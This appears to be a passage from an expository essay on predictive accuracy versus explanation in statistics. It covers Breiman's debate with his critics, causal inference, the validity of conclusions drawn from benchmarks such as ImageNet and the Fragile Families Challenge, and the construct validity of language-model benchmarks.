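Statisticians check a model's fit with formal tests and with plots of its residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted values. Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and standard tests didn't reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He also reported that William Cleveland, a founder of residual analysis, had admitted in a 1993 seminar that it can't reveal a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions.

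Neyman and Pearson's work explains why, since a test has power against particular alternatives and a general check must spread its power over many. Seven variables have 28 possible squares and products. If only one belongs in the model, a test of all 28 needs about three times as many cases as a test of the right one to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. With 30 variables there are 465 squares and products, and the general test needs about ten times as many cases as the test of the right one. The researcher rarely knows which term to test. Breiman added that the tests no longer apply if the researcher adjusts the model until it fits. Many models therefore pass, and a yes-or-no test can't rank them.

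Cox agreed that unfocused tests of a model are rarely helpful, but he denied that good statisticians pick a standard model and check it mechanically. He wanted a model that connects with background knowledge, points towards a process that could have generated the data, and has parameters with a clear meaning in the subject. He also wanted the model to fit adequately. He saw fit as broadly related to predictive success, but "not the primary basis for model choice". He suspected that weak data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than poor analysis does.

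Breiman answered that people who analyse data with ready-made software outnumber statisticians like Cox by at least 100 to 1. The ratio was a guess, but Cox's description of good practice doesn't resolve the problem, because following it requires expertise that most users of the software lack.

### Accuracy as a measure of imitation

Breiman thought the obvious way to test a model was to give it the same inputs as nature and compare the two outputs. When there are too few data for a separate test set, researchers can use cross-validation, in which they repeatedly set aside a different part of the data, fit the model to the rest and average the errors on the parts set aside. The size of the prediction error can rank models that all pass a test of fit, which only accepts or rejects each one.

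Predictive accuracy ranks models only on cases like those in the data. Cox pointed out that researchers often want predictions for quite different conditions. He asked how an epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop in Britain, and how many fewer cancers Americans would get if doctors cut medical X-rays by a tenth. Nobody had test cases for either question. Cox argued that such forecasts become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted the passage and wrote "I agree."

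He conceded more than he seems to have noticed, because any question about the effect of changing something is also about conditions that differ from those in the existing data. For example, we might ask whether dexamethasone would save lives if doctors gave it to everyone, but ordinary hospital records don't cover that situation.

Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, mostly agreed with Breiman but warned that a test set is usually a random sample of the current population, while the model will be applied to a future one. For this reason, his company rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. In one study with test samples from one, two and three years later, a large scorecard that used 27 characteristics of each customer beat a smaller one on every sample, although only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant.

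Kass raises the same objection for science. Cross-validation assumes that the test data are equivalent to the new data a scientist cares about. He finds this assumption appropriate for many problems in technology and business but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific settings. Scientific results last when researchers confirm them in different but related situations, which in neuroscience might mean other recording devices or other species. Breiman advised Hoadley to update the model with data from the new context. A lender can do that as new repayments arrive, but a scientist usually wants a finding that holds where nobody has yet collected data.

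### Accuracy first, interpretation afterwards

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. To show how easily people understand trees, he described presenting one that predicted delays in criminal cases to a group of Colorado judges. One branch separated off District N, where cases took longer, and on his way out he heard a judge say that he had known "those guys in District N were dragging their feet". The story also shows how easily people treat a predictive split as a cause, since District N may simply have had harder cases.

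A random forest, which Breiman invented, is a collection of decision trees that vote on each prediction. The algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the training cases and considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each split. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten datasets he reported. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a dataset of images of letters, and from 25.3% to 24.2% on one about diabetes. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. He still thought researchers should "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

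To measure how important a variable was in a random forest, Breiman shuffled its values among the cases that each tree had not been grown on and recorded how much the error rose. He took a larger rise to mean a more important variable. He tried this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables per patient. He estimated each error rate by averaging over 100 random splits, each with a tenth of the patients set aside.

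| Model | Variables used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% |

In the logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their standard errors, so researchers would usually have called them the most important. Yet a regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest's most important variables were 12 and 17, which are highly correlated, like the two blood markers in the earlier example. Either one supplied most of the forest's accuracy.

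This also helped to explain why an earlier analysis of the same records had given unstable results. Peter Gregory, a Stanford doctor, had concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 mattered. Efron and Persi Diaconis repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the patients and found that none of the four was chosen in more than 60% of the resamples. Breiman pointed out that a selected model tends to include either variable 12 or variable 17, but not both. He concluded that higher predictive accuracy is associated with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

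The example supports a narrower claim, that the regression's low accuracy was a useful warning not to trust its coefficients. Researchers who looked only at the coefficients would have missed it. But the regression did better with variable 12 alone than with all 19 variables, and Breiman's plots showed that the estimated risk of death changed almost linearly with variables 12 and 17. So the shape of the data model was probably not the main problem. The regression had to estimate 19 coefficients from 32 deaths, so its estimates had high variance. The comparison also involves few errors, about 19 for the forest and 27 for the full regression, and an error rate measured on 155 patients has a standard error of nearly three points. Breiman had also picked variables 12 and 17 using all the patients, so the error rates for those variables alone are probably somewhat too low.

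Efron asked in what sense a hepatitis variable such as 12, 17 or 19 is "important". In the resamples, 12 or 17 had appeared 60% of the time and 19 had appeared 59%. Breiman admitted that importance has no satisfactory theoretical definition. Hoadley doubted that anyone can measure it, because he expected that for any accurate model in which a variable is important, someone could build an equally accurate one without that variable. Breiman identified the variables only by number, so a doctor reading the paper learns which columns predict death but nothing about the disease.

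Hoadley also disputed that accuracy requires complexity. His large scorecard, a logistic regression, slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called the company's methods an exception.

### Whether accuracy identifies causes

Efron's main objection was that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes, whereas the post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly. Breiman replied that if a model predicts only slightly better than a baseline such as predicting that everyone survived, nobody can have much faith in the causes it identifies. He argued that more accurate models give people more reason to trust the variables they pick out.

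The RECOVERY trial is a counterexample to Breiman's rule. About three-quarters of the patients survived in both groups, so the best yes-or-no prediction is survival for everyone, and knowing who received dexamethasone doesn't reduce the errors. By Breiman's rule we should put little trust in the trial, but it is excellent evidence that the drug lowers deaths, because a computer assigned the treatment at random. Conversely, the drug chart in the invented hospitals helps predict deaths but gives the wrong sign for the drug's effect. The rule is more sensible for ordinary records, where a large amount of unexplained variation may include the effect of a confounder, but even there high accuracy doesn't show that the variables are causes.

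Breiman also compared complex algorithms to modern physics. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's equations, but physicists accept this and extract what information they can. However, physicists rely on relativity in conditions that nobody has observed, where a random forest built from hospital records would be untested.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, reread Breiman's paper in 2020. He had once assumed that Breiman was separating models that describe data from models of how data arise. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he concluded that both of Breiman's cultures describe data, one with interpretable models and the other with uninterpretable ones.

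Pearl's notation makes the missing distinction exact. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability if someone makes x hold for everyone. In the invented hospitals,

P(death | drug) = 24.9%

P(death | do(drug)) = 22.9%

A test set from the same records can confirm the first figure, but it can't confirm the second, however large it is.

The statistician Ying Nian Wu wrote to Pearl that all models are for prediction, and that a causal model merely predicts under a different distribution. Hernán and colleagues' phrase "counterfactual prediction" expresses a similar idea. Pearl objected that a researcher can't learn from this single category which questions a model can answer or where the necessary information must come from. To answer a question about an intervention, the researcher needs experimental data or assumptions about what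 such data would show.

### Prediction, estimation and attribution

In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, published nineteen years after his reply to Breiman, Efron (2020) separated prediction from two other tasks that regression had traditionally combined with it. Estimation means using noisy data to learn the surface, which is the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. Attribution means assigning significance to individual predictors. Efron calls random forests, neural networks and similar methods "pure prediction algorithms", which neglect estimation and attribution.

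Efron used records of 812 very sick babies at an African facility, 207 of whom died. A single logistic regression on 11 measurements estimated how the probability of death depended on them, identified six of them as statistically significant, and predicted the outcome incorrectly for 18% of the babies. A random forest had a cross-validated error of 17%, or about one more correct prediction per hundred babies, but it would not give a researcher the regression's table of estimates.

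Efron's other example used the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had prostate cancer. Ordinary regression can't estimate 6,033 coefficients from 102 cases. A random forest built on half of the men misclassified only one of the other 51, and over 100 random splits the most common number of errors was two. On the same task, a neural network made seven or eight errors and a support vector machine made 11.

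The forest is accurate without solving the problem of attribution. If a researcher tested every gene at the 5% level, about 300 would be significant even if none were related to cancer. Pure prediction algorithms avoid this multiple-testing problem by combining many weak predictors, whereas traditional methods look for a few strong ones. Breiman advised finding the most accurate model and then interpreting it, but an accurate model may not contain a short list of variables to interpret.

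Efron concluded that the algorithms are a powerful addition to statistics but need substantial development before scientists can use them routinely. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of "Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution" by Bradley Efron*, saw more of a continuum between old and new methods and expected each to improve the other.

### The claim that the two cultures have merged

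Pearl thought Breiman's advocacy of algorithms was justified only after a causal model had settled what to adjust for. A researcher could then leave the fitting to an algorithm that nobody can interpret. Many researchers now work this way. Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling*, describe them as a third, hybrid culture in which the distinction between prediction and inference "melts away". Its members use machine learning to estimate causal effects, measure variables, and test theories by their predictions.

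One of their methods for estimating effects is the T-learner ("T" is for "two"). The researcher trains one algorithm on treated patients and another on untreated patients. Each algorithm then predicts what would have happened to the patients in the other group, and the researcher averages the differences between the outcomes with and without treatment. In the invented hospitals, a T-learner trained with data on each patient's breathing support would correctly estimate that dexamethasone lowers the death rate by 2.8 percentage points. Without that data, it would estimate that the drug raises the death rate by 3.2 points. Both algorithms would still predict the correct death rate for new patients in their own group, so a test set would not reveal the error. The method assumes that treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded features.

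Machine learning has a similar limit when it is used for measurement. Researchers have trained algorithms to estimate poverty from satellite images, treating household survey results as the correct answers. These estimates are much cheaper than new surveys, but the original surveys contain errors, and Daoud and Dubhashi show that the algorithm adds its own. Even an algorithm that matched the surveys perfectly would reproduce their errors.

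Daoud and Dubhashi also want scientists to compete on shared tasks, as machine-learning researchers do. They recognise that a referee can score predictions against held-out outcomes, but that no real dataset contains the true effect of a treatment on each person. The referee therefore needs information that the competing algorithms can't supply. Daoud and Dubhashi suggest using the result of a randomised trial as the answer, or simulated data in which the researchers set the effect themselves.

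So researchers have merged their techniques, but a prediction and a causal estimate still need different evidence. In *Reasoning Using Data*, Baiocchi and Rodu (2021) replace the two cultures with three kinds of reasoning, which fit this difference better. Warranted reasoning relies on designs such as randomised trials, model reasoning relies on models such as linear regression, and outcome reasoning is what they regard as the new approach Breiman was describing. Outcome reasoning with a test set can justify each of a T-learner's two models, but comparing their predictions to estimate an effect also requires warranted or model reasoning. *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, a Cambridge statistician's commentary for the 2021 reprint of Breiman's paper, also describes the boundary between the cultures as very blurry. He sees a deeper division between analysts who start with a dataset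 and a technique and those who start with a problem. When clients at his statistics clinic ask how to fit a certain model, he asks why they want to, and they often reply that a supervisor told them to use it.

### Scoring explanations by the forecasts they improve

If a good explanation tells people what will happen when they change something, researchers can score it by how much it improves such forecasts. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, did this for explanations written by AI research agents. An agent explained why a planned change to a machine-learning experiment, such as stronger regularisation, should affect the result. A language model then forecast the size of the effect under three conditions. It saw a description of the experiment alone, the description with the matching explanation, or the description with a "donor" explanation written for another experiment.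 If R is the average error of the forecasts in each condition, the explanation's credit is:

gain over the description = R(description) − R(matching)

gain over a donor = R(donor) − R(matching)

The explanation seems to add something specific to the experiment only if both are positive. The study covered 336 cases: 120 in artificial learning tasks, 72 on predicting how molecules behave in laboratory toxicity tests, and 144 on 24 public datasets of other kinds. The forecasts were complete before the researchers looked at the outcomes.

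The forecasting model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made two separate forecasts in each condition. The toxicity results, in units of AUC, were:

| What the forecaster saw | Average gap between its two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| Matching explanation | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| Donor explanation | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |

The matching explanations made the forecasts 64.5% more consistent but hardly more accurate, and the donor explanations did about as well. On the public datasets, the explanations widened the forecaster's 80% intervals by about 21%, but those intervals contained the true result only 49% of the time, compared with 51% without explanations. More than half of these explanations reached the forecaster as empty forms, mostly because the step meant to extract their claims failed to return a valid response. Ning and colleagues later gave the full text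 of every explanation to a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and again found no detectable gain in accuracy.

They describe the credit as unconfirmed, which is a weaker claim than that the explanations were worthless. In the toxicity tests and the public datasets, the donor explanation concerned the same task and change and differed only in the random seed, so it was nearly as relevant as the matching one. In the artificial tasks, where donors concerned a different change, the matching explanations beat them on one of the measures but did not clearly beat the bare description.

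The forecaster made better predictions when it was given a correct explanation. Ning and colleagues built 40 tasks in pairs, one with a straight-line relationship and one with a curved one, and had the forecaster predict how much adding squared terms would improve accuracy. Squared terms raised accuracy by 11.4 points on average in the curved tasks and lowered it by 1.1 in the straight-line tasks. A forecaster that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would be off by about 6.3 points on average, and with the description alone the forecaster's error was 6.4. Adding a true note about the shape of the relationship cut the error to 3.8, while a false note raised it to 8.2.

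This design meets part of Cox's objection, because the forecasts are about the results of a deliberate change rather than more cases from the same records. But a correct explanation has no credit if the forecaster already knows it, or if it is too general to imply a number. A text can also have high credit without explaining anything. When Ning and colleagues gave the forecaster an exact numerical signal of the result, its forecasts improved in all 144 cases tested. Similarly, a note that the barometer had fallen would have high credit for a storm forecast.

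Predictive credit therefore measures how much useful information a text gives a particular forecaster. Positive credit would be a good reason to take an agent's explanation seriously, but researchers would still have to test whether the information concerns a cause, for instance by changing only the supposed cause. Ning and colleagues built the tasks with straight and curved relationships, so they knew that the true note gave the real reason.

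## What a benchmark score does and does not show

Breiman took a low error on new cases as a sign that a model had captured how nature works. Researchers now draw similarly broad conclusions from benchmarks, which are fixed prediction tasks with public data, a test set, a metric and a ranking of models. Many have concluded from rising scores that computers are getting better at recognising images. When every model predicted people's lives poorly, some asked whether those lives are unpredictable.

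Under the three conditions described earlier, a score alone estimates only the model's error on further cases from the population that supplied the test cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step generalisation, and they argue that any broader conclusion requires additional assumptions and evidence for them.

### From a score to a conclusion

Their account comes from psychological testing. An applicant completes some number sequences, an examiner counts the right answers, and an employer reads the total as a sign of general ability and offers a job. Psychologists have studied for decades what justifies each of these moves, under the name of validity theory. In the version developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score. They write the need for added assumptions as

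M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the added assumptions, and I for the conclusion that follows from the two together.

To check a conclusion drawn from benchmark scores, a researcher first states it exactly, including the tasks and populations it covers. She then lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores and gathers evidence for and against each one. Finally, she narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports and checks the narrower version in the same way. Broad conclusions need more conditions, and one failed condition can invalidate the argument.

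Many conclusions share intermediate steps, so Freiesleben and Zezulka separate five kinds of inference and give conditions for each:

| Inference | What the researcher concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will have about the same error on further cases from the same population | Test cases independent of the model, drawn independently from one population, and numerous enough |
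| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Similar performance on related tasks and populations; scores on one metric informative about others |
| Conceptualisation | It will do as well on the task in general, such as recognising images | The benchmark describes the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | Varied models, plentiful data, and all relevant features measured |
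| Decision | People should act on the model's scores by a certain rule | The rule reflects benefits and harms, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

The conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. For example, a researcher who only wants to know which of two models is better can use a test set that makes both look worse than they are.

### ImageNet and progress in image recognition

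ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known contest, models classified photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate about 11 percentage points lower than its closest rival's, which did much to turn the field towards deep learning. The lowest reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers saw this as progress in image classification generally.

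Researchers had tuned their models on the same ImageNet test photographs for years, so it was unclear how well the models would generalise to new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They chose images uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, and gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions for checking the labels. With one guess per photograph, the models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

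Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write L for an error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the populations from which they come:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The last bracket is chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 photographs it is about one point at most, so it can't explain the drop. The first bracket is the effect of adapting models to the old test set. If that were the main cause, the newest models should have fallen furthest, since they came after the most tuning. They fell slightly less, and accuracy on the new set followed a straight line:

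new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A gain of one point on the old photographs came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. The best model led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old photographs and by 28.2 on the new ones. Adaptation that lowered every model's score on the new photographs by the same number of points would not show up in this comparison, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

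The middle bracket is a distribution shift, a difference between the population a model was tested on and the one it is used on. Here the shift came from a detail of how people had filtered the photographs. For each image, the researchers recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category in question. They then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels, and got very different results:

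| How they chose the new photographs | Average share of workers who confirmed the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the shares measured for the old photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only those with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest share in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of filter moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range between the networks that came after AlexNet.

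In the first row, accuracy fell by 11.8 points even though the new photographs appeared to match the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the fall to noise. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured shares were imprecise. The paper compares the problem to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that landed heads every time. The kept coins look two-headed until they are flipped again. Likewise, the Flickr candidates were generally less clear than photographs that had already passed ImageNet's filter, so a high share among them was more often luck. (Significant results that shrink on replication involve the same kind of selection.) When 40 workers judged each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this bias, the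 paper estimates that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points in its own measurement of the drop remain unexplained.

The models had mostly not been fitted to the peculiarities of the old test photographs, which is reassuring. But the new photographs were harder, so an accuracy of 83% depends heavily on how carefully someone removed the confusing pictures.

Models' rankings also carry over to new datasets better than their accuracy does. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who tested 16 ImageNet networks on other image datasets and found the ranking almost perfectly preserved. In another study, six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains on another dataset, ImageNot. But absolute accuracy drops sharply from one dataset to the next, and small corruptions of the images can cause large errors.

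How well a score reflects skill at image classification in general also depends on the categories and the metric. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, though an estimated 20% of the photographs have several plausible ones. The organisers also added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder. The five-guess rule only partly compensates for the single label. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses this breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full credit, while a model that names two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and objects visible in the street behind the dog gets none.

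Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the conclusion to rankings. The methods that won on ImageNet were also better at recognising images elsewhere, which is real progress in image classification. But the 3.57% error rate is a poor guide to how often a network would mislabel photographs from another source. The rankings are also less informative near the top, because the gaps between models narrowed when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

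### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) turned a long-running American study of thousands of children born in large cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents, into a prediction contest, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, recorded between the child's birth and the age of nine, and had to predict six outcomes at the age of 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Entrants saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers withheld the rest, which no outside researcher had seen.

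The organisers received 457 applications and valid predictions from 160 teams, which they scored by R², the share of the variance in new cases that a model explains. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For comparison, the organisers ran a simple four-variable regression that used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many of the entries. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

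The generalisation step is sound, because nobody could tune a model to outcomes that nobody had seen. Unlike on ImageNet, the scores are more reliable than the ranking of the models. When researchers resampled the test families, the winning model for grades changed more than half the time, but every model still predicted poorly.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, thought that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020). She thought it was too early to know which, so the results do not establish that lives are inherently unpredictable.

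*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) groups the noise, bias and variance of the earlier formula into two parts. Irreducible error is the noise, here the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical. Learning error combines the bias and the variance. A contest score measures only the sum of the two parts. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible kinds of child, but the entrants could learn from the grades of at most 2,121 children. Much of the error could therefore be learning error, which data on more families would reduce.

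Irreducible error also depends on what researchers recorded and when. To see what the survey had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades the winning model had predicted badly. Grades ran from 1 to 4. The model predicted 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he got 1.75 because in the term that counted he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at the age of nine could have recorded that. A girl called Lola got 3.75 against a predicted 3.04. When she was small and her mother was in difficulties, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. The survey could have included a question about such help but didn't. A third child, Hennessey, had answered at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but their relationship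 was violent. She got 1.25 against a predicted 2.71.

These stories are plausible, but they can't show how much of the total error comes from each source. The interviews took place after the event, when it is easy to find a reason for any grade. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which reduces this problem. The stories do show why "more data" is an ambiguous remedy. More families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error, while more questions per family would reduce irreducible error but could make the model harder to learn.

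The score can also mislead. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the training families had been evicted, and R² values are hard to compare between outcomes that differ so much in frequency. Suppose a model picked out a tenth of the families, 22% of whom would be evicted, compared with about 4% of the rest. Its R² would be only 0.05, about what the best entry achieved. The model would be nearly useless for predicting which families would be evicted, but it would have found a group with five times the risk of the others.

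Later studies give mixed evidence on whether the result extends to other people and life outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of Americans in their forties in which models reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages but predicted total income and employment poorly. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports on thousands of models for each of hundreds of life outcomes. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the winning models did little better than an extremely simple benchmark. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports a similar difficulty even with rich survey data and records of a full population.

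Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that, with the data researchers typically have, predictions of many life outcomes will be better than chance but poor, especially for young people and marginalised groups. A claim about how predictable life itself is would require meeting the two conditions for predictability, and the contest met neither fully.

The result is still awkward for social science. Researchers had published more than 750 articles from the same data, and Salganik and colleagues ask how researchers who understand these families so well could predict so little. One answer is that they understand less than they thought. Another is that prediction is the wrong test, since a study can establish what affects a group's average without making it possible to predict individual outcomes, as the RECOVERY trial did with dexamethasone. The small gain over four variables doesn't show which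 answer is right, because a cause may matter a great deal to some children and still explain little of the variation among all children.

### A classifier in another hospital

Distribution shift is easier to study when researchers know its source. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Their images came from two Dutch hospitals that prepared and stained tissue differently. Each hospital supplied ten slides, which yielded thousands of small image patches. They trained the network on one hospital's patches and set aside two slides for testing.

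The AUC was 0.98 on the unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from the other hospital. The network still performed well at the second hospital, but it put three times as many pairs of cancerous and healthy patches in the wrong order. A developer who had tested only at the first hospital would have had a valid score but would not have known about this drop. Both figures are averages over five training runs, with a spread of one or two points between runs. The uncertainty about new patients could well be larger, because there were only ten slides per hospital.

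Pizzochero and Ratti use the example to ask whether such a network predicts anything, as philosophers of science use the word. They start from the philosopher Roger White's 2003 distinction between accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates a fact if it entails the fact, the fact is true, and someone constructed the theory to entail it. The theory predicts the fact if the first two conditions hold but nobody constructed it to entail the fact. General relativity predicted that the sun bends starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expedition later confirmed it. If Einstein had adjusted the theory to produce the right amount of bending, the agreement would have been less impressive. Philosophers known as predictivists hold that predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones.

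Pizzochero and Ratti reject a literal reading of White's definition, under which every correct answer on an unseen patch is a prediction because training never fitted the network to that patch. They argue that training selects a network for the patterns in its data rather than for individual answers. An unseen slide from the first hospital contains the same patterns as the training slides, including the hospital's way of staining, so they count a correct answer on it as accommodation. A slide from the second hospital shares the cancer patterns but not the staining patterns, so a correct answer there is part accommodation and part prediction. If an input shared no patterns with the training data, a correct answer would be luck.

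To place answers between the two extremes, they define a prediction score. The network turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, in which images that it treats alike lie close together. The score is the average distance D from a new image to its k nearest training images, rescaled:

S = D / √2

The score is 0 if the image coincides with training images and 1 if it is as unlike them as possible. With k = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network was less confident on images with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti found similarly low scores for a protein model with 650 million parameters, which had to fill in hidden parts of 300 proteins added to a database years after its training. They conclude that most successful outputs of machine-learning models lean strongly towards accommodation.

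A defender of machine learning can reply that this criterion counts too much as accommodation, because every forecast from experience relies on something that old and new cases share. Sailors who forecast the tides from the moon had only the pattern of past tides to go on, so by this standard they were accommodating tomorrow's tide. Predictivists also have a reason to value prediction that still applies here. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober connected the distinction between prediction and accommodation to overfitting, which a test on unseen patches guards against.

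Pizzochero and Ratti anticipate part of the objection. They note that Einstein's data also contained the effects of gravity, but answer that he chose his theory partly for principles that did not come from those data. A neural network's only constraints from outside its data are generic. This answer distinguishes Einstein from the network, but it does not distinguish the sailors from the network, and few people would deny that sailors predicted the tides.

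The prediction score is also weaker evidence than it looks. It measures distance in the network's own representation of images, and a network tends to place an image near training images of the class it assigns. Correct answers could therefore have low scores even on quite unfamiliar tissue. With k = 1,000, the median score for correct answers was 0.18 at the first hospital and 0.19 at the second, so it hardly differed between them, although Pizzochero and Ratti regard the change of hospital as important.

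Their argument is more convincing about what a test can establish. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining could have scored just as well on that hospital's unseen slides. It would have done worse at the second hospital, so the 0.94 is better evidence than the 0.98 that the network responds to cancer. This agrees with Kass's point that scientists trust findings that hold up in different but related situations. The evidence covers only the differences between these two hospitals, and a third might use another scanner or treat other kinds of patients.

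### What language-model benchmarks measure

The problem of conceptualisation is most acute in tests of language models, because developers use these tests to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Even if a model has never seen the questions, its score may reflect something other than the intended ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what someone wants to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that conclusions about a hidden ability also require a theory of that ability and how it relates to others, which nobody yet has for language models.

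*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently assessed the same articles agreed only moderately. The paper also gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The numbers in those questions were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

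In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks that measure something else.

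Benchmarks of reasoning agreed with benchmarks of knowledge about as well as with each other. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when developers described them as testing the same thing, whether refusal of harmful requests or social bias, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues estimated that sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, made two benchmarks' rankings more alike by about twice as much as sharing a concept did (0.275 against 0.138).

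The overlap between reasoning and knowledge scores doesn't prove that they measure the same ability. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at most things. Reading and arithmetic scores would also rise together among children aged five to fifteen. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. They also acknowledge that safety may have several parts that need not go together, in which case weak agreement between safety tests would not mean that the tests are bad. Some benchmarks passed, including those for refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which could be told apart clearly even though models that refused more of one tended to refuse more of the other.

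Their best evidence concerns individual benchmarks, especially BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a developer could improve that result by making a model reason better without reducing its prejudices.

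## When an accurate prediction does not justify an action

A hospital that has tested a risk score on its own patients can base some decisions on an accurate forecast alone, but not others. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions about rain. An official considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter who sees clouds and is considering an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella won't change the weather.

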